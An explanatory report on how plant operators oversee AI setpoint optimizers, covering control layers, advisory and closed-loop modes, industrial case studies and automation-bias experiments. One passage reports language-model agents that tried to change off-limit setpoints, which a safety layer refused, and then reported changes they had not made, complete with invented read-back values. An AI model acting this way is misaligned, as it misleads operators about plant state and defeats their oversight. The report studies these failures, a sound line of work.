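# Human oversight of AI-optimized industrial control when operators defer to recommendations

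## How AI sets operating targets in a plant and what operators oversee

Chemical plants, power stations and data centres run continuously, and their staff try to keep temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near target values called setpoints. Operators and engineers have long chosen setpoints from experience or with conventional optimization software. Companies now also use AI, which either proposes a setpoint to an operator or writes it directly to the control system. In both cases a human operator, usually in a control room, remains responsible for how the plant runs. Oversight is the operator's work of finding and correcting bad setpoints. It weakens when operators start accepting the AI's proposals without checking them, because they are then responsible for decisions they haven't examined.

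*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), for example, simulates a plant in which a heated tank turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The reaction absorbs heat, so a hot jacket around the tank has to keep supplying it. In normal running, the liquid is at about 336 K (63 °C) and the plant makes roughly four tonnes of acetone an hour. The temperature setpoint can be anywhere from 325 to 340 K, and an automatic safety function cuts the heating at 348 K. A higher setpoint speeds up the reaction, but it also uses more heat and leaves a smaller margin below the 348 K cutoff. The plant is hypothetical, and industry runs this reaction as a gas at much higher temperatures, so the numbers only illustrate how the parts work together.

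### The control layers

*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, divides process control into four tiers. The bottom tier consists of field devices, which in this example are a temperature sensor in the tank and a valve that regulates heat to the jacket.

Above them sits the feedback controller, which holds the temperature at its setpoint. Once a minute it subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint to get an error, *e*, and computes

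heating = *b* + *K* × *e* + *I*

where *b* is the normal heating level, *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts, and *I* is a running total that grows for as long as the error lasts. Suppose an operator raises the setpoint from 336 to 338 K. With Vyas and Mercangöz's tuning, the 2 K error adds 6% of full heating at once, and the running total adds a little under 1% more for every minute the gap stays that wide. In their test of this loop the temperature settled in about ten minutes. Most controllers in the chemical industry belong to this family, known as PID control, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Nothing in the formula tests whether 338 K is a sensible target. The controller drives the temperature to a bad setpoint exactly as it does to a good one.

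A feedback controller of this kind handles one variable. But in the reactor, more heat produces more hydrogen, which raises the pressure unless the vent opens further. Model predictive control accounts for such connections by using a mathematical model of the process to plan ahead. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software starts from the plant's current state and computes the series of moves that would keep the predicted values closest to their setpoints without breaking any limit. The software applies only the first move, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Vyas and Mercangöz's plant has no model predictive controller, but one added to it could plan heating and venting together.

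The optimizer, at the top level, chooses the setpoints. A conventional optimizer calculates the steady operating point with the best economic result, given current prices, a model of the plant and the permitted limits. Himmel and colleagues put the interval between these decisions at hours to a few days. The best operating point changes with the plant and its market. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* lists equipment availability, economic conditions and process disturbances among the causes. For example, the optimizer might lower the reactor temperature when steam becomes more expensive, or raise it when the catalyst has lost activity.

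Machine learning can support any of these layers, and at the top it can replace the conventional calculation of setpoints and update them much more often. An article in the refining trade magazine PTQ (*Catalysis 2026 Issue*, 2026) describes a commercial platform whose AI agents learn by trial and error in a simulation built from plant history, then issue new setpoints every few minutes. An operator who might once have had a whole shift to think about a new target then has only a few minutes before the next one arrives.

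### Alarms and automatic shutdown

An alarm system works alongside these layers and notifies an operator when the process is leaving its normal range. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Safety engineers sometimes count this response as a protection layer, a safeguard that stops an accident independently of the other safeguards.

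When the process crosses a hard limit, the safety instrumented system's sensors, logic and valves take it to a safe state without an operator. Engineers call this a trip. In the example, the trip at 348 K stops the heating and starts emergency cooling. It stays in force until the temperature has fallen below 345 K and the system receives a reset request. HSE's *Functional safety* notes that companies normally design the everyday control system to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents. Failures of that system can lead to accidents, so HSE's *Control systems* insists that protective systems be sufficiently independent of it, with attention to anything the two share, such as power, wiring routes or maintenance staff.

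In the simulated plant, the feedback controller computes a command, the operator or AI may alter the targets and equipment states behind it, and any active trip then overrides the result. An AI in the supervisory position can therefore change the temperature setpoint or start a standby pump, but it cannot raise the 348 K limit or cancel a trip. No command, including one from a trip, takes effect if the equipment cannot carry it out. For example, a heating valve that has jammed open will not close when commanded to.

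The permitted band of 325 to 340 K offers less protection than it may appear to. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that limits on the setpoint do not guarantee that the process itself will stay within safe limits. The jammed valve would carry the temperature past any setpoint, and a permitted 339 K might produce more hydrogen than a partly blocked vent could discharge. The process can also waste heat, make poor product or wear out equipment early without causing a trip, and the operator typically has to choose the right response to these problems. *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) describes operators in refineries and chemical plants as supervising the process and issuing control actions, no longer controlling it directly.

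### One recommendation, from sensor to plant

Suppose the optimizer arrives at 338 K instead of 336 K. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a sequence of steps for a different simulated chemical plant, which fits the reactor well enough. The supervisor in that paper is a large reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

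Software first summarizes the active alarms, current setpoints, earlier actions and last four hours of measurements. It also estimates how long each variable will take to reach its limit by dividing the remaining distance by the rate of change. For example, a reactor at 336 K that is warming by 2 K an hour and trips at 348 K has six hours left. The model takes this summary as input, can test changes in a process simulation, and proposes one action.

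The model's proposed change then goes through two checks. The first applies fixed rules on whether the setpoint is within its band, whether the step is too large, and whether enough time has passed since the last change. The second simulates the next six hours with and without the change. It rejects a change that would cause a trip or bring one closer, or that would leave a margin of less than 3 °C below the temperature limit if that margin is at least 1 °C smaller than with no action. For the example reactor, that would block a move with a predicted peak above 345 K if leaving the setpoint alone would keep the peak at least 1 K lower. After a rejection, the model may revise its proposal once. If the revision is also rejected, the setpoint stays the same.

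In Alhazmi's design, an accepted action goes straight to the control system after a three-minute delay. Where an operator decides, the proposal appears on a screen, typically with the old setpoint, the new one and the expected benefit. If the operator accepts, the feedback controller receives the new setpoint of 338 K, the heating valve opens further, and the tank warms over about ten minutes.

The same simulation supplies both the forecast and the check, so an error in it can pass through both, as Alhazmi acknowledges. Alhazmi also gave the simulation the exact state of the plant and the disturbance acting on it, which no real plant could provide. If the simulation leaves out the effect of a worn catalyst, the forecast looks good, the check passes and the screen shows a reassuring result. An operator who studies only that screen is relying on the same evidence. To check the result independently,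 the operator needs information the optimizer did not use, such as a reading from a second thermometer, a laboratory sample, or a technician's remark that the vent valve has been sticking.

### Advice or direct control

In advisory mode, the optimizer recommends setpoints and an operator decides whether to enter them. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* presents an advisory system for an oil-producing plant, with recommendations meant to increase daily oil output. In closed-loop mode, the optimizer writes setpoints directly to the control system while an operator supervises. Google's data-centre cooling system moved from advice to direct control. The platform in PTQ also begins in advisory mode so that operators can compare its guidance with their own intuition before it switches to closed-loop mode, but this trial period is informative only if they make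 the comparison.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies in six other countries, treats the two modes differently. It advises plants to put recommendations from "passive" AI through their existing procedures for approving changes. It urges caution with "active" AI, which influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial control.

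The difference between advisory and closed-loop mode can shrink in practice. Human-factors researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting a machine does. In advisory mode the operator is meant to decide, but if the operator accepts every recommendation within seconds, the machine is effectively deciding, and the plant runs as it would in closed-loop mode with a short delay. The degree of automation has then risen without any change to the software, and the operator is as responsible as before.

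### Four oversight tasks

The operator's job is to judge each recommendation, monitor its effect, intervene when something is wrong, and run the process when the AI is off. Operators do all four tasks worse when they defer, which means accepting a recommendation because the system made it, without a check that could have led them to reject it.

The operator judges the move to 338 K by asking whether it makes sense today, given the feed, catalyst and vent. An operator who defers skips this check, and following a wrong recommendation is a commission error. Many such errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other available information. For example, an operator shows this bias by seeing the second thermometer read 4 K higher than the first and accepting the move anyway, on the assumption that the optimizer has allowed for the difference.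 In closed-loop mode, the engineers who set the optimizer's limits beforehand do most of this judging, and the operator's other tasks become more important.

Operators monitor the process after the setpoint changes. Temperature is easier to monitor than pressure because the pressure loop in the simulated reactor takes about half an hour to settle, three times as long as the temperature loop. Trouble with hydrogen may therefore show up after the operator's attention has moved elsewhere. An operator who never asked what the change should do has no expectation to compare with the trend on the screen. Complacency is checking or monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. It leads to missed problems as well as wrong actions. If the AI overlooks a drifting pressure, a complacent operator does too. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of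 automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

Intervening may mean returning the temperature to 336 K, cutting the feed or switching the optimizer off. It requires situation awareness, which is knowing the state of the process, what that state means and where the process is heading. Operators who defer to the AI gradually lose this awareness, because they skip the small checks that give them much of their current knowledge of the plant. They can still disable the AI, but will tend to do so late and without a clear idea of what to do next.

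Operators also have to run the process without the AI, either by hand or on fallback control, the conventional controllers and rules that take over when the AI is off. Deferring to the AI weakens this ability over months, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need during an outage. Alhazmi describes how plants fall back on alarms, manual intervention or automatic shutdown when a severe disturbance or equipment failure breaks the assumptions behind the automated layers. An operator who has not chosen a reactor temperature for a year may therefore have to choose one during an emergency.

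### Justified reliance and deference

An operator can accept nearly every recommendation and still be doing the job well, provided the ones they reject are the wrong ones. For example, an optimizer might make 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A careful operator rejects exactly those 20. An inattentive operator also rejects 20, but at random, perhaps because they arrived at busy moments. Both operators accept 98% of the recommendations, but the inattentive one lets through, on average, more than 19 of the 20 wrong ones.

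Distinguishing the careful operator from the inattentive one requires measuring both the share of right recommendations each accepts and the share of wrong ones each rejects. The careful operator scores 100% on both, while the inattentive one scores 98% on the first and 2% on the second. A log of acceptances is not enough to calculate either share unless someone later works out which recommendations were wrong.

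The number of recommendations also affects how closely operators can check them. At a 2% error rate, an optimizer that makes one recommendation a day gives a wrong setpoint about every seven weeks, while one that makes a recommendation every five minutes gives nearly six wrong setpoints a day, among 288. Nobody can examine 288 recommendations a day in depth, but operators do not need to do so for their reliance to be justified. A small, easily reversed move in the middle of the band may need no more than a look at two instruments, while a move to 340 K during work on the vent needs a proper check. Reliance is justified when the depth of checking fits both the consequences of an error and the optimizer's reliability under present conditions.

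An optimizer that is right 98% of the time on average may be much less reliable under present conditions. AI models can lose accuracy as plant conditions move away from those in their training data, a problem known as drift. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and all 20 fall among the 40 that follow a change of catalyst. The optimizer is then right only half the time during that period and always right outside it. An operator who has kept comparing its recommendations with independent readings will probably notice the problem within a handful of them. But an operator who stopped comparing while the optimizer was reliable sees the same screen and accept button as before, and has no particular reason to start checking again.

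## From advice to direct control in working plants

Operators need time to check and carry out an AI's recommendations, and companies have handled this differently. Google stopped asking its data-centre operators to approve each change. A Japanese chemical plant did the same after a six-month trial, while a German chemicals producer still leaves the decision to its operators. All three have published more about energy savings than about how their operators now work.

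### Google's cooling system

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Operators vetted and implemented the recommendations themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But the operators also said that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

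By August 2018 the AI was controlling cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The AI chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met the safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked and applied the chosen settings.

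Google restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some possible savings. At launch, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline, which is performance before AI control. About nine months later it was around 30% below, and Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the accumulation of training data. They give no matching figure for the advisory period, so the gain from ending manual implementation is unknown.

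Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which appear here roughly in the order in which they come into play:

1. The AI estimates its confidence in every possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. Two layers of software verify the chosen actions. The first uses constraints that the operators defined, and the second uses the local control system's own constraints.
3. The AI, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant communication with the equipment on site.
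4. Software continuously monitors whether AI control is violating a safety constraint.
5. If it is, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
6. The switch is gradual, to prevent sudden changes in the cooling.
7. Conventional rules on site take over whenever AI control ends.
8. Operators can override the AI at any time, and their commands take precedence over its actions.

Only the last of these needs a person to act while the system is running. In 2016 operators judged individual recommendations. Two years later they used their judgement mainly to set constraints in advance and to decide when to end AI control. Gamble and Gao write that operators are "always in control", which is a fair description of their authority, but an operator still has to notice a problem in time to use it. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators overrode the AI or how often the system automatically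 switched to a neutral state.

The confidence filter also removes a clue that the AI may be performing poorly. An operator who receives several odd recommendations in a row may conclude that the AI is unreliable under present conditions. The direct-control system discards low-confidence actions before anyone sees them. This protects the cooling system, but the operator sees only the action that passed, which looks the same whether the system discarded a few alternatives or nearly all of them.

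### Four years of AI control at a chemical plant

Since 2022, the synthetic-rubber producer ENEOS Materials has used AI to run a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and so less steam. Conventional controllers had not done this well. The control-system maker Yokogawa supplied a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, to take over the valves. The program sets valve positions directly, a level below where most optimizers work.

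Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of conference coverage that Yokogawa sponsored in 2026, describes how the plant introduced the AI. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from plant data and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The AI then took direct control for 35 days in January and February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product.

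The company formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after what Yokogawa (2023) described as almost a year of successful field testing. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, reported no problems with the model in that time and said steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control.

Nobody at Yokkaichi now approves individual valve movements. Rule-based limits constrain the AI, and the plant has kept its alarms and interlocks, which automatically block or stop unsafe operation. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control.

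According to staff interviews in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, several operators phoned a colleague during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it themselves, but at least some of them wanted permission first. No one took manual control during those 35 days, but this does not show that the operators saw no reason to.

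The operators' unease was reasonable, because an unfamiliar action may be a discovery or a mistake. One of Google's operators was surprised when the AI learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which turned out to save energy. At Yokkaichi, the interviewee says operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the AI. Their reliance may be justified after a long run of good results, or it may be complacency. Staff describe the AI as 100% reliable, which gives operators little reason to keep checking. When the shift teams adjusted the valves themselves every 15 minutes, they had nearly 100 occasions a day to look closely at the column. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports how closely operators watch it now, or whether they still practise running it by hand.

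Yokogawa has since applied the same method to a larger process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gas, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). The companies introduced the agents in three phases and connected them through the existing control system to keep its safety functions. In initial results, the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, fell by 10–15%, though the companies were still evaluating the system.

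### Operators' approval in newer systems

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals producer, uses an advisory system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A dashboard recommends an efficient way to run the plant under current conditions. The operator makes the final decision and can ignore the system if they distrust it. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product had fallen by around 6% in the first applications.

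Part of that saving comes from running with less margin. Plants that separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, often use more energy than necessary so that the product meets its specification even when conditions change. COMPAS looks for an operating point that uses less steam and still meets the specification. This leaves less room for error, so an operator judging its advice needs to consider whether the feed is about to change. The reported savings suggest that operators follow at least some of the recommendations, but Evonik gives no acceptance or override rates.

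Honeywell's Experion Cognition combines advice with automatic action, mainly to deal with abnormal situations. The company introduced it in June 2026 after a live demonstration at petrochemical producer Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell (2026) says that the platform acts "on behalf of the operator", but its announcement does not specify which decisions at Borouge need an operator's approval, what limits apply to the others, or who can switch the system off. The published benefits are projections. Process Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports the "potential" for up to 20% higher efficiency and up to 15% lower operating costs.

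Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes a design in which plant experts verify each situation and its response before the system offers it to operators, so the AI does not make up procedures while the plant is running. Honeywell has also separated the AI from the core control system. The platform can replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value by itself. This can help when a faulty sensor still gives a plausible reading and so triggers no alarm. But the operator then sees an estimate instead of a measurement, and might mistake it for an independent check on the AI unless the display makes the substitution obvious.

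Honeywell expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced staff run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Both changes could weaken oversight, because operators who supervise more equipment have less time to check each recommendation, and less experienced staff are less able to judge whether it is sound.

A related Honeywell product, Operations Assistant, forecasts trouble and leaves the response to operators. Honeywell (2025) reports that in a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, it forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* describes how operators can choose from a list of likely actions and start one with a single click. This removes much of the manual work that Google's operators complained about, but it does not make the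 recommendation easier to judge. Checking therefore becomes the slowest part of the task and the easiest to skip. Another Honeywell tool ranks its recommendations and shows the value of each adjustment, as Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) reports. Operators can then see the value they would lose by refusing a recommendation, but they also need to know the risk of accepting it.

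AI systems based on language models create a further problem for supervisors because they may misreport their own actions. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested language-model agents on real equipment, including a chilled-water system, a fan and a rotor for drying air. A separate safety layer checked every command and refused 25 of the 61 it received over 14 runs, mostly because the agent had tried to change a setpoint that was off limits for that run or had exceeded the limit on total change.

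The safety layer could block a bad command but could not correct what the agent told its users. In at least four runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. During one stretch of more than three hours, it issued no commands but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the equipment. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. An operator who followed only the agent's messages would have been misinformed about the state of the plant, so supervisors need a record of setpoints taken directly from the control system.

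### Operators who override good advice

Operators can also trust an optimizer too little. Most of the evidence concerns conventional model predictive control, which plants have used for decades. Operators can switch such a controller off, or leave it on but narrow its limits until it can hardly change anything. In the reactor example, an operator might narrow the permitted temperature range from 325–340 K to 335.5–336.5 K, which would leave the optimizer running but with a range of 1 K instead of 15 K.

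In the early 2000s, Desborough and Miller drew on Honeywell's experience to estimate, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, that as many as 30% of model predictive controllers were inoperative and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by tightening their limits. If both estimates were right, up to about 60% were doing little or no useful optimization. They don't explain how they arrived at the figures, so both are best treated as rough.

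They had firmer data on the simpler, lower-level feedback controllers. In a sample of 26,000, they classed 36% as "open loop", meaning the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the sampled time. That figure overstates how often operators rejected useful automation, because some of these controllers were in their normal state, such as one that regulates a bypass flow only during startup, and many of those in manual were obsolete or had an operating problem that prevented automatic control.

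In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant who installs optimizers, describes how operators can disable one without intending to. He was called to an oil refinery where the optimizer for a large cracking unit had been off for some time. The operators had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures, pressures and product quality until there was almost nothing left to optimize. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such systems.

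Some of the reasons he gives for switching a controller off reflect sound judgement. The software may lack a limit that operators know is important, its model may no longer match the process, or it may be optimizing for the wrong objective. An operator who stops it for one of these reasons is providing the oversight the plant needs. In other cases, the operator has missed the training or prefers to run the unit by hand. A log that records only "switched to manual" does not distinguish between these cases.

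Operators also have to deal with the immediate problems a setpoint causes, while much of the benefit of a better one goes to the company. McMillan (2013), in *How to Improve Setpoints in Industrial Processes*, argues that without live measures of process performance, operators naturally choose the setpoint that seems least likely to cause disruption, stress or extra work. He warns that without enough training and control-room support, they will put a new control system in manual whenever something unusual happens. The conference abstract *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) similarly describes how operators sometimes return to old habits after the vendor leaves and disable the controls within months.

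One response is to lock some of the limits so that operators can switch the optimizer on or off but cannot gradually narrow its range. Boder notes that few sites do this. Locking them prevents the kind of slow decline he found at the refinery, and an operator who switches the whole system off gives engineers a clear signal to investigate. But an operator worried about a sticking vent valve could no longer take the useful intermediate step of lowering the maximum temperature by 2 K and leaving the optimizer running.

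Under-use and deference can occur in the same control room. An operator who sets tight limits in the morning may accept every recommendation within them for the rest of the day. The limits reduce the harm a bad recommendation can do, but they also block good ones, and the operator may still not be checking the recommendations they allow.

### Measures of use and acceptance

Plants commonly track an optimizer's service factor, the percentage of time it is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites an average of 86% from a survey of advanced process control and 77% from a study of ethylene plants. In a plant that runs all year, 77% would mean the controls were off for about 12 weeks. These figures concern conventional controls and are much more favourable than Desborough and Miller's estimates.

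Part of the difference may arise because a service factor measures how much of the time an application is on, not how well it performs. Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* warns that an application commonly stays on while performing badly. The reactor's optimizer, with its 1 K range, would have a service factor of 100%, and so would an optimizer with its full range whose operator had stopped paying attention to it.

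Management can also pressure operators to keep the optimizer on. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* describes a metals producer whose operators set furnace temperature limits too conservatively, which wasted heat. Among other remedies, the company introduced performance dashboards to hold people accountable and increase use of the controls. This makes sense if the operators are being too cautious. But if managers judge operators by how long the optimizer stays on, an operator who switches it off for a good reason gets a worse score.

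An acceptance rate would show more directly what operators do with recommendations, but the published accounts of Google, ENEOS Materials, Evonik and Borouge do not include one. Field research on the question comes from other kinds of work, such as the retail business where Kawaguchi ran an experiment for *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2020). *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) reports rates for an algorithm that recommends transfers, which operators can accept or replace with their own. Accepted recommendations accounted for about 24% of the amount transferred before the system's full deployment and 74% afterwards. Acceptance rates alone do not show whether the recommendations got better or the operators' checking got worse.

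## Process-control experiments on accepting wrong recommendations

Researchers can use laboratory simulations to test whether operators would catch a bad recommendation, which is seldom clear from plants' acceptance logs. A decision aid gives good advice for an hour or two, then a recommendation that the researcher has deliberately made wrong, and the computer records what each participant looks at before accepting or rejecting it.

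The main process-control experiments used scripted aids, whose right and wrong answers researchers had written beforehand. The aids did not learn from data or estimate their own confidence. Participants were mostly students with a few hours of training, and they usually judged a fault diagnosis rather than a new setpoint. The decision is much the same for both, since the aid proposes an answer and the person can check it against other readings or skip the check.

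### Trust and self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurization plant to study how people choose between automatic and manual control. Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reports four experiments. Participants rated how much they trusted the plant's three automatic controllers and how confident they were in running the plant by hand.

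The two ratings together predicted whether people used automatic or manual control. Lee combined them with each participant's standing preference for one or the other in a time-series model, which follows how the ratings and choices change from one trial to the next. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. In a 1994 journal paper with the same title, Lee and Moray reported that people generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not.

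Reliance can therefore grow even if the automation does not improve. Suppose an operator of the acetone reactor rates both trust in the optimizer and confidence in manual control at 6 out of 10. If a year without practice lowers that confidence to 4 while trust stays at 6, the operator will tend to leave the optimizer on. Lee also found that participants monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. An operator who trusts the optimizer therefore probably checks it less often and has fewer chances to discover that the trust is misplaced.

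Participants were also slow to start relying on automation. In Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, very few switched to automatic control when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand, even when manual control led to a catastrophic failure. Participants did switch to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. Those who stayed with manual control during the disturbances resemble the refinery operators who narrowed their optimizer's limits until it could do almost nothing.

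The levels of trust and use in such studies may not carry over to other groups. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) used undergraduates to repeat a related pasteurizer experiment by Muir and Moray. Their participants used automatic control more often than the original participants, and a different aspect of trust best predicted their overall rating. All the pasteurizer studies are also limited because they record whether people turn automation on, not whether they examine what it proposes.

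### Eighteen correct diagnoses, then a wrong one

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured that examination directly in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in range automatically. When a valve jams or a sensor fails, an alarm comes on, and the operator has to identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair.

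The screen hid the readings for each tank, flow meter and trend graph until the participant clicked on that item, then showed them for ten seconds. The researchers therefore knew exactly which readings each person had opened. Two to four readings were enough to confirm most faults, but the hardest also required test adjustments to tell two possible causes apart.

All participants first learned to do the job by hand and passed a test on it. Fourteen then worked without help throughout, and the other 42 were split equally among three aids. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the repair steps, and the most automated carried out those steps once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the aided participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

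The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row over two hours. On the next fault, it gave a wrong diagnosis that the readings clearly contradicted. Eighteen of the 42 aided participants followed it: 42.9% of those with the simplest aid, 50% of those who also had a list of steps, and 35.7% of those with the most automated aid. The differences between the aids could have been due to chance. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so many of those who followed the aid could probably have avoided the mistake alone.

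The click records show that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. For the other seven, the records support the explanation that they had stopped checking.

While the aid was right, the people who caught its error and those who missed it spent about equally long on each reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as one would expect if they had noticed that a number didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Most of the people who missed the error would still have appeared in a log of opened displays as having made a complete check.

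The aids still prevented more mistakes than they caused. Unaided participants misdiagnosed about 9% of the routine faults over the same two hours, or between one and two faults each. Aided participants got almost all of these right and averaged 0.43 mistakes on the planted fault. On these figures, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it, assuming they kept accepting its errors at the same rate. The severity of each mistake also matters, since one bad setpoint close to a trip limit can do more damage than several small errors elsewhere.

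The most automated aid made participants faster but, on the hardest faults, less thorough. They took about 21 seconds to order the right repair with it and about 28 with the other two aids, although all three gave the same diagnosis. On average, participants opened 93.5% of the essential readings. This share held steady over the two hours, while they gradually, and sensibly, opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. On the hardest faults, however, users of the most automated aid tended to omit the test adjustments, the most laborious part of the check.

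For the last 40 minutes everyone worked without an aid. Participants who had used an aid earlier diagnosed faults as accurately as in the opening session and somewhat faster, so two hours of assistance had not harmed that skill. People who had carried out the repair steps themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the steps for them became slightly worse at it. Manzey and colleagues consider the evidence for this loss weak, but they point out that such effects take months or years to develop in real work, so a two-hour experiment may understate them.

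### How an earlier failure changes checking

Their second experiment tested whether people become less careful as they receive more correct advice, and whether an early failure makes them more careful. It used 88 different engineering students and only the most automated aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, give a fuller account of the preparation, which included about four hours of practice and, on another day, a 45-minute test that everyone had to pass.

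The researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups saw five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and the other two saw 20. In each pair, one group also saw a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The simulation stopped once a participant accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. The table shows how many accepted it.

| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
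|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once early on cut commission errors from 20% to 5%. People who had seen the failure also did more routine checking, opening 97.4% of the essential readings in the longer sessions, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered over roughly the next 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed at the higher level. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been a poor measure of how carefully they worked.

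A longer run of correct advice did not produce more errors. The error rate was lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although the difference was not statistically significant. The students' checking of the essential readings also did not decline significantly during the session. This is some evidence against the idea that each success makes an operator slightly more careless. The students already trusted the aid when they began, and a failure changed their behaviour more than success did. However, a two-hour session is too short to rule out a gradual decline at a plant like Yokkaichi, where operators have had years of good results.

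Experiencing failures in training probably helps people catch only similar failures later. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that participants who had experienced missed alarms in training later overlooked fewer faults but were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

The proportion of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis also varies widely. It was 43% in the first experiment and 20% in the second, and Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same kind of task in which it was 21% and 75%. None of these figures reliably estimates what would happen in a control room, where the operators are professionals and experimenters don't choose when errors occur.

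### Three mechanisms and their remedies

After the critical diagnosis in the second experiment, participants had to report which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. The researchers used these answers and the click records to sort the 11 commission errors by cause.

- **Not checking:** six people had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking without taking it in:** four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was in fact much lower.
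- **Discounting contrary evidence:** one person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

Operators of the acetone plant could disregard the second thermometer, which reads 4 K higher than the first, in three ways. An operator might never look at it, might glance at it and believe that the two agree, or might see the difference and explain it away, but would press the same button in each case.

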